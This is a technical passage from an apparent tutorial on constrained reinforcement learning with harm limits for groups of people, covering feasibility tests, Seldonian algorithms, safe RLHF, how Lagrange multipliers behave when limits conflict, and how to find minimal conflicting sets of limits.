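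The experiment used the simplest version, whose guarantee holds only in the limit. An agent moved along the edges of a small network or stayed where it was. The nodes were divided into three groups by how many edges they had, with rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per step from the least to the most connected group. Without constraints, the agent does best by going to a node in the group with the highest reward and staying there. Eaton and colleagues required an average reward of at least 0.04 per step for every group, and all three groups reached this minimum after a few rounds. When they raised the minimum further, the total reward fell and the groups' rewards converged until they were equal.

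The rewards limit how high the floor can be. If the three groups are weighted by 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, every step earns a weighted reward of 0.6/11, or about 0.055, whichever group the agent is in. No policy can give every group more than that, so these weights are a certificate that any higher floor is infeasible. The experiment's floor of 0.04 was comfortably below this value, and three groups are few enough to list, so the experiment tests neither infeasible limits nor exponentially many groups.

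Making the floor itself the objective turns the method into a feasibility test. The learner drops the total reward and maximises the smallest group reward:

α* = max_π min_g V_g(π).

A common floor is feasible exactly when it is at most α*. If each group has its own floor α_g, the quantity to maximise is the smallest V_g(π) − α_g, which is the common margin stated in terms of rewards. The regulator's average weights are an approximate certificate. The game finds α* only to within a chosen error, so it cannot determine whether a floor closer to α* than that error is feasible.

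### How much data each group needs

So far the tests have treated harms as known, but developers usually measure them on samples. Suppose that they test one fixed policy on n people from each of m groups, and that each person's harm is between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality states that the true average exceeds the measured one by more than t with a probability of at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this to δ/m for each group makes the total probability of an error in any group at most δ. Solving for t gives the margin to add to every measured harm:

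t = √( ln(m/δ) / (2n) ).

With δ = 0.05, the margins are:

| Groups | Samples per group | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.070 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.223 |

Multiplying the number of groups by 100 raises the margin by about a third, while cutting the samples per group to a tenth more than triples it. Group size matters more because the margin depends on the number of groups only through a logarithm. In practice, dividing people more finely both adds groups and makes each one smaller. If the 10,000 people in the first row formed 1,000 groups of 10 instead, the margin would be 0.70, and the test would reveal almost nothing about any group.

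Even a margin of 0.051 is large next to a limit of 6 percent, since a group would need a measured harm below 1 percent to pass. The margin is large because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable harms possible, and rare harms vary less. Student's t-test, which uses the measured variation, gives a margin of about 0.019 for 10 groups of 1,000 people each with 6 percent harm. The test assumes the sample average is roughly normally distributed, and this assumption is less reliable for small groups and very rare harms.

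Data can also support a certificate if every policy is a mix of a few known ones. In the running example, the company could publish test answers in each style and measure the average harm across the three groups. If the lower confidence bound on that average exceeds 6 percent for all three styles, it also exceeds 6 percent for every mix of them. But the true average is only 0.67 percentage points above the limit, and detecting a margin that small with Hoeffding's inequality takes about 46,000 answers per style.

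Some systems can avoid the correction for the number of limits. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) passes a language model's answers through a fixed sequence of filters, for instance for safety and then for uncertainty. The first filter that an answer fails determines the response, such as a refusal, and each response has a loss with its own limit. The algorithm sets the thresholds one after another and keeps every expected loss within its limit but close to it. This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, so the thresholds from a particular sample can still break a limit. The limits cannot conflict if the thresholds can go high enough, because a filter that never triggers incurs no loss. Harm limits for groups can rarely all be met so easily.

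### Algorithms that may return "no solution found"

Developers can also build the statistical test into training. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call algorithms of this kind Seldonian, after a fictional character. The user states each constraint as a quantity g_i that should not be positive, together with the highest acceptable probability δ_i of breaking it. For a harm limit, g_i is the excess C_i − b_i. The algorithm a, given random data D, then has to satisfy

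Pr( g_i(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ_i for every i.

It splits the data in two and uses one part to train a single candidate that should perform well and is likely to pass the test. It then uses the other part to compute an upper confidence bound for every g_i. If all the bounds are zero or less, it returns the candidate, and otherwise it returns "no solution found". The second part must be kept out of training because the candidate may fit chance patterns in the data it was trained on.

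With many groups, this design can use smaller margins than those above. The algorithm returns a candidate only if it passes every group's test, and a candidate that breaks B's limit passes B's test with a probability of at most δ_B. If every δ_i is 5 percent, the chance of returning a policy that breaks any limit is therefore at most 5 percent, regardless of the number of groups. The margin can then be calculated without the factor m, which makes it 0.039 for groups of 1,000. More groups still make it harder for an acceptable candidate to pass, because one unlucky sample is enough to reject it.

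Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95 percent. In another experiment, a Seldonian algorithm adjusted insulin doses in a simulator of type 1 diabetes and never made low blood sugar more common in 200 trials. A standard method often did, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar.

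The guarantee covers only what the algorithm returns. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a policy that someone else has trained.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the design to language models. From separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness they train a reward model and a cost model, which score answers. They then tune the language model for reward under a deliberately strict constraint:

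average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ τ.

Here τ is the harm limit and K depends on the required confidence and the sample sizes. The extra term adds a margin for the final test, which is a t-test on held-out prompts. This margin is enlarged because training evaluates many versions of the model on the same data.

In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and a permitted failure rate of 10 percent, every candidate passed the final test and none turned out to break the limit. If the trials were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. On a model with 3 billion parameters, both the new method and Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the strict constraint or the final test, met the three loosest of five limits. Only the new method met the two strictest, in a single run each. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 judged the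 new method's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 percent of cases and less helpful in 30 percent, so the stricter training did not visibly reduce helpfulness.

These experiments had one overall harm limit, not one per group. The guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, which may not match real harm, and it assumes that prompts after release resemble those in the test. Every candidate in the 30 trials passed, so the trials give no evidence of how often the method would reject a limit it could have met.

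### Why "no solution found" does not prove a conflict

If a Seldonian algorithm returns a policy, that is strong evidence that the limits are compatible. A result of "no solution found" is much weaker evidence that they conflict, because training may have produced a poor candidate or the sample may have been too small. Suppose the company in the running example raised every limit to 8 percent. Equal shares would then meet all three limits with 1.33 points to spare. But with 1,000 samples per group, the Hoeffding margin of 3.9 points would put the upper bound at about 10.5 percent, and the algorithm would return "no solution found". Reducing the margin to 1.33 points would take about 8,400 samples per group.

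At the original limit of 6 percent, the algorithm would most likely give the same answer, this time because no policy meets all the limits. The company cannot tell the two cases apart from a rejection alone, but it eventually can by collecting more data.

A test that can conclude either way needs evidence about all policies. Gangrade, Saligrama and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback*, give such a test for single-step decisions where each score is an unknown linear function of k known features of the action. The test estimates the sign of the common margin, Γ. In each round, it picks the action that would leave the most room under the limits if the unknown functions were as favourable as the data still allow. It then observes the scores and adds the score for the limit that looked tightest to a running total. This total tends to rise if the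 limits are compatible and fall if they conflict. The test stops when the total is further from zero than chance and the remaining uncertainty about the functions could explain, and its answer is wrong with probability at most δ.

The average number of rounds grows roughly as k²/Γ², and again only logarithmically with the number of limits. The dependence on Γ is unavoidable, so a margin one tenth the size takes about a hundred times as many rounds. In the running example, with harms as fractions, 1/Γ² is 22,500. If Γ is exactly zero, no amount of data is guaranteed to settle its sign.

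Testing feasibility is usually still faster than finding the best policy, because the test can concentrate on the safest actions. Gangrade and colleagues give the example of a firm that hires online workers and wants a minimum quality. The firm only needs to try its best workers to learn whether it can meet that minimum. To get the most work done while meeting it, the firm also has to measure workers whose quality is close to the minimum, which takes far longer.

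The test gathers information by taking actions, so if the scores measure harm to people, some of them are harmed during the test. Choosing the most promising action exactly is also computationally intractable in general, even with a single limit, and Gangrade and colleagues use an approximation in their simulations.

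## What the multipliers do when the limits cannot be met

Developers often start training without testing whether the limits are compatible. If the limits conflict, the first sign usually appears in the multipliers.

### Growth without end

The usual rule for adjusting multipliers is dual ascent. After each change to the policy, training adds to every multiplier a step size η times the excess harm to that group, and never lets a multiplier fall below zero:

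λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + η (C_i(π) − b_i)).

In the running example, the excess for group i is 4 − 10x_i percentage points. The shares sum to 1, so the three excesses sum to 12 − 10 = 2 under every policy. Each update therefore adds 2η to the sum of the multipliers, or more when the floor at zero limits a multiplier's decrease. If the multipliers start at zero and η = 0.1, they sum to at least 200 after 1,000 steps.

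Suppose the company recomputes the best policy at every step, using the current multipliers. An answer in group i's style is then worth r_i + 10λ_i, where r_i is its reward, and the whole stream goes to the style worth the most.

| Step | Style of the stream | Excess for A, B, C | Multipliers afterwards | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −6, 4, 4 | 0, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | B | 4, −6, 4 | 0.4, 0, 0.8 | 1.2 |
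| 3 | A | −6, 4, 4 | 0, 0.4, 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | C | 4, 4, −6 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | B | 4, −6, 4 | 0.8, 0.2, 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | A | −6, 4, 4 | 0.2, 0.6, 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 7 | C | 4, 4, −6 | 0.6, 1.0, 0.8 | 2.4 |

From step 5 on, the styles B, A and C repeat in that order, and each round of three adds 0.2 to every multiplier. After 1,000 steps the multipliers are 66.8, 67.2 and 67.0, which sum to 201.

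Any infeasibility certificate implies this kind of growth. If the weights w_i give every policy a weighted excess of at least z* > 0, then each update raises Σ_i w_i λ_i by at least ηz*, so at least one multiplier must grow without bound.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) gives an early version of this result for single limits. It sets a separate limit for every state in which a simulated robot might start, and trains a neural network to output a multiplier for each state. From some states no policy can meet the limit, as when a car is too fast and too close to an obstacle to brake in time. The excess is then positive under every policy, so the multiplier tends to infinity. Ma and colleagues interpret a multiplier of zero as a limit met with room to spare, a positive finite one as a limit only just met, and an infinite one as a limit that no policy can meet. In their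 experiments they treated any multiplier above 2 as infinite, a threshold they chose to suit the scale of the rewards and costs. In one simulated episode the multiplier rose above 2 while moving blocks were in the robot's way, and it fell quickly once the blocks had moved away.

Their proof does not cover limits that can each be met alone but not all together. In the running example, A's excess is −6 whenever A gets the whole stream, so A's multiplier does not rise at every step, and only the weighted sum is certain to rise. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a successor method and proves that it converges for convex problems, but the proof also assumes that optimal multipliers exist.

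Diverging multipliers also provide a proof that the limits conflict. *Infeasibility detection with primal-dual hybrid gradient for large-scale linear programming* (2021) analyses a related algorithm that alternately updates a linear program's solution and multipliers. If the program is infeasible, the multipliers diverge along a fixed direction, and that direction is an infeasibility certificate. In the running example, dividing the multipliers after 1,000 steps by their sum gives weights of 0.332, 0.334 and 0.333, almost exactly the equal weights that prove the conflict. The company could have stopped after 13 steps, when the multipliers were 1.0, 1.4 and 1.2. These give weights of 0.28, 0.39 and 0.33, which already form a certificate because all three are below 0.4.

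### Why the reward stops mattering

Dividing the Lagrangian by 1 + Σ_i λ_i doesn't change which policy is best, but it shows the reward's share of the total weight. When the multipliers sum to 201, the reward has a weight of 1/202, or about 0.5 percent, and the harms have the rest. *CSPO* (2026) describes an existing method that, for a single limit, multiplies its objective by 1/(1 + λ) to keep training stable when λ is large.

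The rewards in the running example differ by at most 5, and the three styles are worth the same once C's multiplier exceeds A's by 0.5 and B's exceeds A's by 0.2. After that, the multipliers grow at the same average rate. If one grew more slowly for long, its group's style would drop out of the stream, the group's excess would rise to 4, and the multiplier would catch up. Equal growth means equal average excess, so each style's share averages one third whatever the rewards are. If an answer in A's style earned 100 instead of 10, the multipliers for B and C would first have to climb more than 9 points above A's, but the long-run shares would be the same.

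Averaged over the run, each group faces 6.67 percent harm and the reward is 7.67. No single policy in the run achieves these averages. A company that stops training and releases the latest policy leaves two groups facing 10 percent harm.

Once the reward no longer has any influence, the step sizes determine how the excess is divided among the groups. Suppose C's multiplier had twice the step size of the other two. For all three multipliers to grow equally fast, C's average excess would have to be half as large as A's or B's. The excesses would then be 0.8 points each for A and B and 0.4 for C. Engineers usually choose step sizes to keep training stable, but here that choice would also determine how much of the harm each group bears.

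### A ceiling for limits that can be met

When the limits leave some room, the multipliers that training is aiming for cannot be arbitrarily large. Let λ* be the optimal multipliers and R* the best reward under the limits, and take a policy π° that stays under every limit by at least the common margin ρ. No policy can push the Lagrangian above R* when the multipliers are optimal, so

R* ≥ R(π°) + Σ_i λ*_i (b_i − C_i(π°)) ≥ R(π°) + ρ Σ_i λ*_i.

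Rearranging gives the ceiling:

Σ_i λ*_i ≤ (R* − R(π°)) / ρ.

The sum of the optimal multipliers is at most the reward lost by switching to the policy with the most room, divided by the common margin. *Online Convex Optimization with Perturbed Constraints* (2019) credits work by Uzawa in 1958 for the underlying fact that optimal multipliers are bounded under Slater's condition. *On distributed convex optimization under inequality and equality constraints* (2010) proves a bound with the same fraction.

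Suppose each of m groups has its own style and a limit of 9.5 percent. The common margin ρ is then 10/m − 0.5, which shrinks as groups are added. If rewards differ by at most 5, no policy change can give up more than 5 in reward, so the ceiling is at most 5/ρ. This bound is 10 for ten groups and 190 for nineteen. At twenty groups the margin is zero and there is no ceiling.

The actual multipliers may be far from it. Suppose one style earns 10 and all the others earn 5. Raising the limit of any other group by one point would free a tenth of the stream for the best style and add 0.5 to the reward, so each of those groups has a multiplier of 0.5.

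| Groups | Common margin (points) | Ceiling from the reward spread | Smallest sum of optimal multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 19 | 0.026 | 190 | 9 |
| 20 | 0 | none | 9.5 |
| 21 | −0.024 | – | no optimal multipliers exist |

At 19 groups, the ceiling is much higher than the multipliers' actual sum because it allows for a loss of the whole spread of 5, while moving to equal shares would lower the reward by only 0.24. The sum barely changes between 19 and 20 groups, but with 21 it has no limit. Moderate multipliers therefore don't show that the limits leave a comfortable margin. Even when the limits can't all be met, the multipliers can grow slowly. With 21 groups, the excesses sum to only 0.5, so at a step size of 0.1 the multipliers take 3,800 steps to reach a sum of 190.

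The inequality is more useful for bounding the common margin from the multipliers. If a run settles with optimal multipliers that sum to 201 and rewards differ by at most 5, the common margin is at most 5/201, or about 0.025 points, so the limits are barely feasible at best.

During training the multipliers can overshoot their optimal values. Germano, Stradi and colleagues (2024), in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints*, bound the overshoot for an algorithm that does not know the margin ρ in advance. With m limits and L steps per episode, the multipliers sum to at most 20mL²/ρ² throughout the run, with high probability. Halving the margin therefore quadruples the bound.

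The result applies only if the margin ρ is at least L√(20m) / T^(1/8), where T is the number of episodes. In the running example with limits of 8 percent, the margin is 0.0133 as a fraction, so the condition would require about 10^22 episodes. For smaller margins, Germano and colleagues rely on a cap of T^(1/4) on each multiplier, which is about 32 after a million episodes. If the constraints come from a fixed distribution, the guarantee for these smaller margins is weaker, and the total shortfall in reward and the total violation may grow like T^(3/4) instead of √T. Both results assume a margin of zero or more, so neither applies when the limits conflict.

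### Repairs that loosen the limits silently

Caps on multipliers are common in practice. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent has its own multiplier, and the update after every episode keeps it between 0 and λ_max. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the exact best response to a fixed policy is "bang-bang", meaning that the multiplier goes to zero if the policy meets the limit and to its maximum if the policy breaks it. Their method searches for an intermediate value instead.

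The theoretical case for capping the multipliers depends on all the limits being achievable together. *Distributed saddle-point subgradient algorithms with Laplacian averaging* (2015) explains that a cap is harmless as long as the permitted range still contains the optimal multipliers, and it calculates such a range from a policy that stays strictly under every limit. If the limits conflict, no such policy exists, and there are no optimal multipliers for the range to contain. The cap then turns each strict limit into a penalty of at most the cap per unit of excess harm, so breaking a limit can be the best choice.

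How the groups share the excess depends on which cap the developers use. If M caps the sum of the multipliers, the multipliers that penalise a policy most put all of M on the group with the largest excess, so training maximises the reward minus M times that excess. Until the largest excess reaches its minimum, reducing it by one point lowers the reward by 0.7, because the company has to move a tenth of the stream from A's style to B's, which lowers the reward by 0.2, and another tenth to C's, which lowers it by 0.5. With any cap above 0.7, training therefore reduces the largest excess to its minimum, and each group ends 0.67 points over its limit.

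If each multiplier has its own cap M, the objective is instead the reward minus M times the sum of the positive excesses. That sum is at least 2, and it is exactly 2 for every mix that gives no group more than 0.4 of the stream. These mixes all have the same penalty, so the one with the highest reward is chosen. For any cap above 0.5, A and B get 0.4 each, C gets the remaining 0.2, and the whole excess of 2 points falls on C. For caps between 0.2 and 0.5, serving C would lower the reward by more than it would lower the penalty, so C gets none of the stream and faces 10 percent harm, as if it had no limit.

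Developers can also keep the multipliers bounded by adding a term that penalises large ones, as *Distributed Regularized Primal-Dual Method* (2016) does. Harms can then exceed their limits by an amount that depends on the strength of this regularisation. If the added term is (ν/2) Σ_i λ_i², each multiplier settles at its group's excess over the limit divided by ν, or at zero if the group is within its limit. In the running example with ν = 1, the excesses are 0.43, 0.63 and 0.93 points. Regularisation loosens even limits that do not conflict. For example, with only the limits for A and B in force, B's multiplier has to be 0.2, so B's harm settles 0.2 points above its limit.

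| Repair | Shares (A, B, C) | Harm to A, B, C (percent) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the sum, above 0.7 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 6.67, 6.67, 6.67 | 7.67 |
| Cap on each multiplier, above 0.5 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 6, 6, 8 | 8.2 |
| Cap on each multiplier, between 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 4, 6, 10 | 9.2 |
| Regularisation with ν = 1 | 0.36, 0.34, 0.31 | 6.43, 6.63, 6.93 | 7.79 |

These are the outcomes if training converges. In each case the multipliers stop growing, the reward looks healthy, and the program doesn't report that a limit is being broken. Someone who records the multipliers can still notice. With a high cap on each multiplier, only C's stays at the cap, while B's stays 0.3 below it and A's 0.5 below. A multiplier stuck at its cap indicates which group's limit the system is breaking. Other updates explicitly set how far to relax each limit during training, as in *Every Sample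 Counts* (2026), and a later section covers them.

### Fixed penalties for language models

Some recent work on language models drops the adjustable multiplier altogether. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, maximise

R(π) − λ max(0, C(π) − b)

with a fixed penalty weight λ, so harm counts only when it exceeds the limit. They prove that the excess is at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the reward.

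Let π* be the best policy that meets the limit and π̂ the best policy under the penalty. Since π* incurs no penalty, R(π̂) minus the penalty of π̂ is at least R(π*), so π̂ earns at least as much reward as π*. The same inequality implies that the excess of π̂ is at most (R(π̂) − R(π*))/λ, which is at most R_max/λ when rewards lie between 0 and R_max.

The argument depends on π*, which exists only if the limit can be met. Pandit and colleagues consider a single limit, but a developer could give each of several groups its own fixed penalty. The objective is then the same as the one produced by capping each multiplier. With rewards of up to 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives λ = 100, which should keep the excess to at most 0.1 points. In the running example, however, C would still be 2 points over its limit, even with a weight of 1,000.

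In practice the researchers chose a moderate weight by trial instead of calculating it from R_max. Human judges compared the resulting model's answers to 1,172 prompts with those of a model trained by Safe RLHF, which adjusts a multiplier. With ties counted as half a win, the new model won 59 percent of the comparisons on harmlessness and 54 percent on helpfulness. These results do not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the new model was also trained with a different measure of harm, a classifier trained on "safe" and "unsafe" labels instead of comparisons between answers.

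### Normalised multipliers: Constrained GRPO

Another way to keep multipliers within bounds is to make all the weights sum to 1. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, do this with a softmax, which turns unrestricted numbers z into positive weights:

λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_R) + Σ_j exp(z_j)).

The reward gets the remaining weight, λ_R. No weight can exceed 1, but the ratio λ_k/λ_R, which acts as an ordinary multiplier, can still grow without bound. Multipliers of 66.8, 67.2 and 67.0 would appear as three weights of about 0.33 and a reward weight of 0.005. Developers using this scheme should therefore watch for a reward weight that shrinks towards zero.

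The method builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models with reinforcement learning. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers. "Group" here means the answers sampled for one prompt, not a group of people. GRPO scores each answer by its advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

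With limits in force, there are two orders in which to do the arithmetic. A developer can first mix reward and costs into one number with the weights λ and then normalise the mixture. Or one can normalise the reward and each cost separately and then mix the results. Girgis and colleagues show that in the first case the effective weight of cost k is

λ_k σ_k / σ_S,

where σ_k is the standard deviation of that cost within the batch of answers and σ_S is that of the mixture. A harm that occurs in 1 percent of answers has a standard deviation of about 0.1, and a reward that half of the answers earn has one of 0.5. Equal weights on paper would then give the harm only a fifth of the reward's influence.

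The shared denominator σ_S also depends on all the weights, so changing one multiplier rescales every other term. For a single prompt, all terms shrink or grow together, but σ_S changes by different amounts for different prompts, so the balance over the training set shifts. Normalising first removes this coupling. The weights then affect each other only through the softmax, where a larger weight for one cost leaves less for the others. However, training no longer optimises the original Lagrangian exactly, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge, so the ceiling derived above does not carry over directly.

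They compared the two orders in three settings. The first was a grid of 100 cells, a fifth of them lava, where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. Each violation rate had a limit of 1 percent. The comparison ran over 512,000 training episodes and five random seeds. When they normalised first, both rates rose towards their limits, so the agent used the risk it was allowed, and learning was more stable. When they mixed first, both rates fell almost to zero early on and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small.

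The second setting was a driving benchmark with a 3-billion-parameter model. The targets were for 99 percent of drives to avoid collisions where the car was at fault, 99 percent to stay on the drivable area, and 99 percent to follow the right direction of travel. Normalising first gave an overall score of 0.774 on real scenes and 0.516 on harder synthetic ones, compared with 0.743 and 0.436 for mixing first. PPO-Lagrangian, an established method that trains a second network to predict future reward, scored 0.737 and 0.536.

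When the program mixed its signals before normalising them, the multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and the reward weight fell towards zero. The target was still not met, while progress along the route, which the reward encourages, kept improving for a long time. When the researchers normalised first, the drivable-area measure improved within about 1,000 training steps. The way a program combines its signals can therefore push the reward weight towards zero, which looks just like the effect of an impossible limit.

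It is unclear whether the three targets could all be met at once on the test scenes. On the real test scenes, the new method avoided at-fault collisions in 95.7 percent of drives and stayed on the drivable area in 92.8 percent. No method in the comparison avoided at-fault collisions in as many as 99 percent of drives, not even a rule-based planner with privileged information. The targets may have conflicted, but the shortfall could also be a failure to generalise, because the models were trained on other scenes.

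The third setting was school mathematics. The reward favoured short solutions, and the constraints covered correctness, format and whether the answer was an integer. The thresholds were targets meant to stop the model from giving up correct answers to write shorter solutions. GDPO, an earlier method, also normalises first but has no learned multipliers. The share of correct answers was as follows:

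| Model size (parameters) | Normalising first | Mixing first | GDPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 71.2% | 64.0% | 62.9% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 80.2% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 88.7% | 73.1% | 76.8% | 89.1% |

At the largest size, solutions averaged 120 tokens when mixing came first and 257 when normalising came first. With mixing first, the constraint on correctness was evidently too weak to counter the reward for brevity. These results support normalising first, but all three experiments concern kinds of error, and none sets separate limits for groups of people.

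### Damping the oscillations

Multipliers can keep oscillating even when the limits are compatible. This happens in the running example when only the limits for A and B are in force, again with a step size of 0.1 and a full recalculation of the policy at every step. After the first step, B's multiplier is 0.4 and the whole stream switches to B's style. A's multiplier then rises to 0.4 while B's falls to zero, and the stream switches back. This cycle repeats forever, and the sum of the multipliers stays at 0.4. On average each group faces 5 percent harm, which is within its limit, but each policy leaves one of them at 10 percent.

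The first widely used remedy came from control engineering. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed that dual ascent acts as integral control: the multiplier is a running total of past excesses. A running total responds late, so it overshoots. They added a proportional term, which responds to the current excess, and a derivative term, which responds to its rate of change. In outline, with constants K_P, K_I and K_D and the excess e_t at step t,

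λ_t = max(0, K_P e_t + K_I Σ_{s≤t} e_s + K_D (e_t − e_{t−1})).

The extra terms damp the swings but add more settings to tune, as *CSPO* notes. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) introduces a controller that also estimates disturbances and includes both PID control and plain dual ascent as special cases. *LOCU* (2026) objects that, when there are several limits, methods of this family add all the costs into one number, which obscures which way each limit pulls the policy.

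None of this helps when the limits conflict. If a group's excess stays at 0.67 points, the proportional term is constant and the derivative term is zero, but the integral term keeps growing.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) apply a more recent remedy, optimistic updates, to language models in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. They explain the oscillation with a simple game in which one player chooses x to raise the product xy and the other chooses y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take simultaneous steps of size α, they spiral away from the solution, and each step multiplies their distance from it by √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5 percent a step, or about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. The average of their positions can still approach the solution, but developers release the final model, and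 averaging a large model's parameters is rarely practical.

An optimistic update predicts the next gradient from the last two. Where plain dual ascent uses the current gradient g_t, the optimistic version uses

2g_t − g_{t−1}.

If the excess is falling, the correction slows the multiplier before it overshoots. In a test problem with two possible answers, the one with the higher reward was limited to a probability of at most 0.3. Plain updates kept oscillating, while optimistic updates converged. Li and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful under one safety constraint, using deliberately large step sizes to destabilise the standard method. The optimistic version met the constraint with competitive rewards, while the standard version ended up less safe. The experiment therefore shows that the optimistic method handles large step sizes better, but not necessarily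 that it would outperform a carefully tuned standard method.

The convergence proof assumes Slater's condition. Without it, optimism doesn't change how fast the multipliers grow. In the running example the excesses sum to 2 at every step, and 2 × 2 − 2 = 2, so the sum of the multipliers rises by the same 0.2 per step as long as none is held at the floor of zero. In their language-model experiment, Li and colleagues update the logarithm of the multiplier to keep it positive. With this update, a constant excess makes the multiplier grow at least exponentially, so in a run with conflicting limits the reward would lose its influence on training much faster.

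### Telling infeasibility from slow learning and oscillation

A rising multiplier can mean that a limit is impossible to meet, or only that the multiplier has not yet grown large enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for breaking a limit and warns that the limit stays broken if the penalty adjusts too slowly. In the running example with only the limits for A and B, B's multiplier has to reach 0.2. With a step size of 0.0001, the whole stream stays in A's style and the multiplier rises by 0.0004 a step, so B faces 10 percent harm for the first 500 steps. During those steps, the excess harm is constant and the multiplier grows in a straight line, exactly as they would if the limit were impossible to meet.

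Oscillation is also an ambiguous sign of conflict. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) describes the typical pattern, in which the multiplier and the constraint value oscillate with a fixed phase difference. When the three limits in the running example conflict, each group's excess also alternates between 4 and −6. Only the average excess shows whether the limits conflict. Every group averages 0.67 points above its limit when all three limits are in force, and both groups average 1 point below when only two are.

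The strongest check is to divide the multipliers by their sum and test whether the result is an infeasibility certificate. If it passes, the limits cannot all be met. A failed test is less informative, because the multipliers may not yet have settled into the right proportions. The other signs are easier to observe but can be misleading, particularly if a cap or normalisation hides the multipliers' growth.

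| Sign | Limits cannot all be met | Learning is too slow | Training oscillates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess averaged over many steps | Stays above zero for at least one group | Starts above zero and eventually falls | Near or below zero for every group, although single policies break limits |
| Sum of the multipliers | Keeps rising unless a cap or regularisation stops it | Rises, then levels off | Swings without a lasting rise |
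| Multipliers divided by their sum | Settle into fixed proportions, apart from swings | Shift until the policy catches up | Keep swinging |
| Effect of larger multiplier steps | Faster growth with the same average excess | Limits met sooner, if the multipliers were the slow part | Wider swings |
| Effect of PID or optimistic updates | Smaller swings, but the growth continues | Little, if the policy is the slow part | Swings shrink or die out |
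| Multipliers tested as a certificate | Pass once the proportions are close enough | Always fail | Always fail |

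## Finding which groups' limits are in conflict

A certificate or multipliers that keep growing can show that a set of limits conflicts, but many limits in the set may play no part in the conflict. A minimal conflict set, which optimisation researchers call an irreducible infeasible subsystem, leaves those out. No policy meets every limit in it, but if any one is removed, some policy meets the rest. In the running example, the limits for A, B and C form such a set because the company can meet any two of them but not all three. No limit in the set is more responsible for the conflict than the others.

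### The deletion filter

The standard way to find a minimal conflict set is the deletion filter, which Chinneck and Dravnieks published in *Locating Minimal Infeasible Constraint Sets in Linear Programs* (1991). It starts with all the limits and removes them one at a time, testing after each removal whether some policy meets all those that remain. If so, it puts the limit back. Otherwise, the limit stays out.

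Suppose a fourth group, D, also reads the company's stream. Every answer, whatever its style, has a 5 percent chance of harming D, and D's limit is 7 percent.

| Limit removed | Limits tested | Shares (A, B, C) that meet them | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | Put A back |
| B | A, C, D | 0.6, 0, 0.4 | Put B back |
| C | A, B, D | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | Put C back |
| D | A, B, C | none | Leave D out |

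The filter returns A, B and C. These limits must conflict, because the filter leaves a limit out only when the remaining limits still conflict. The set is also minimal, meaning that removing any one of the three ends the conflict. The filter put each limit back because some policy met all the other limits remaining at that point, which included the other two in the final set.

The filter needs one test per limit. Chinneck (2007) points out in *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization* that these tests are fast for linear programs because the solver can start each one from the previous solution. With many limits and slow tests, an additive method can be faster. It adds limits in a fixed order until the set becomes infeasible, keeps the last limit added, and starts again with the kept limits in front. A binary search can find that last limit because adding a limit never makes an infeasible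 set feasible. With 1,024 limits and a conflict among three of them, the search takes about 10 tests for each of the three, or roughly 30 in all.

The elastic filter lets the solver exceed any limit and minimises the total excess. It then makes the exceeded limits strict and solves again, repeating until no solution remains. In the running example, the smallest total excess is 2 points. If the solver puts all of it on C, C's limit becomes strict. The excess then moves to B and after that to A, until all three limits are strict and the problem is infeasible. D's limit is never exceeded. Each round with a solution must exceed at least one limit in every conflict set, so there are at most as many such rounds as there are limits in the smallest conflict set. The limits made strict can include some from other, larger conflict sets, so Chinneck recommends running the deletion filter on them afterwards.

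### How large a conflict set can be

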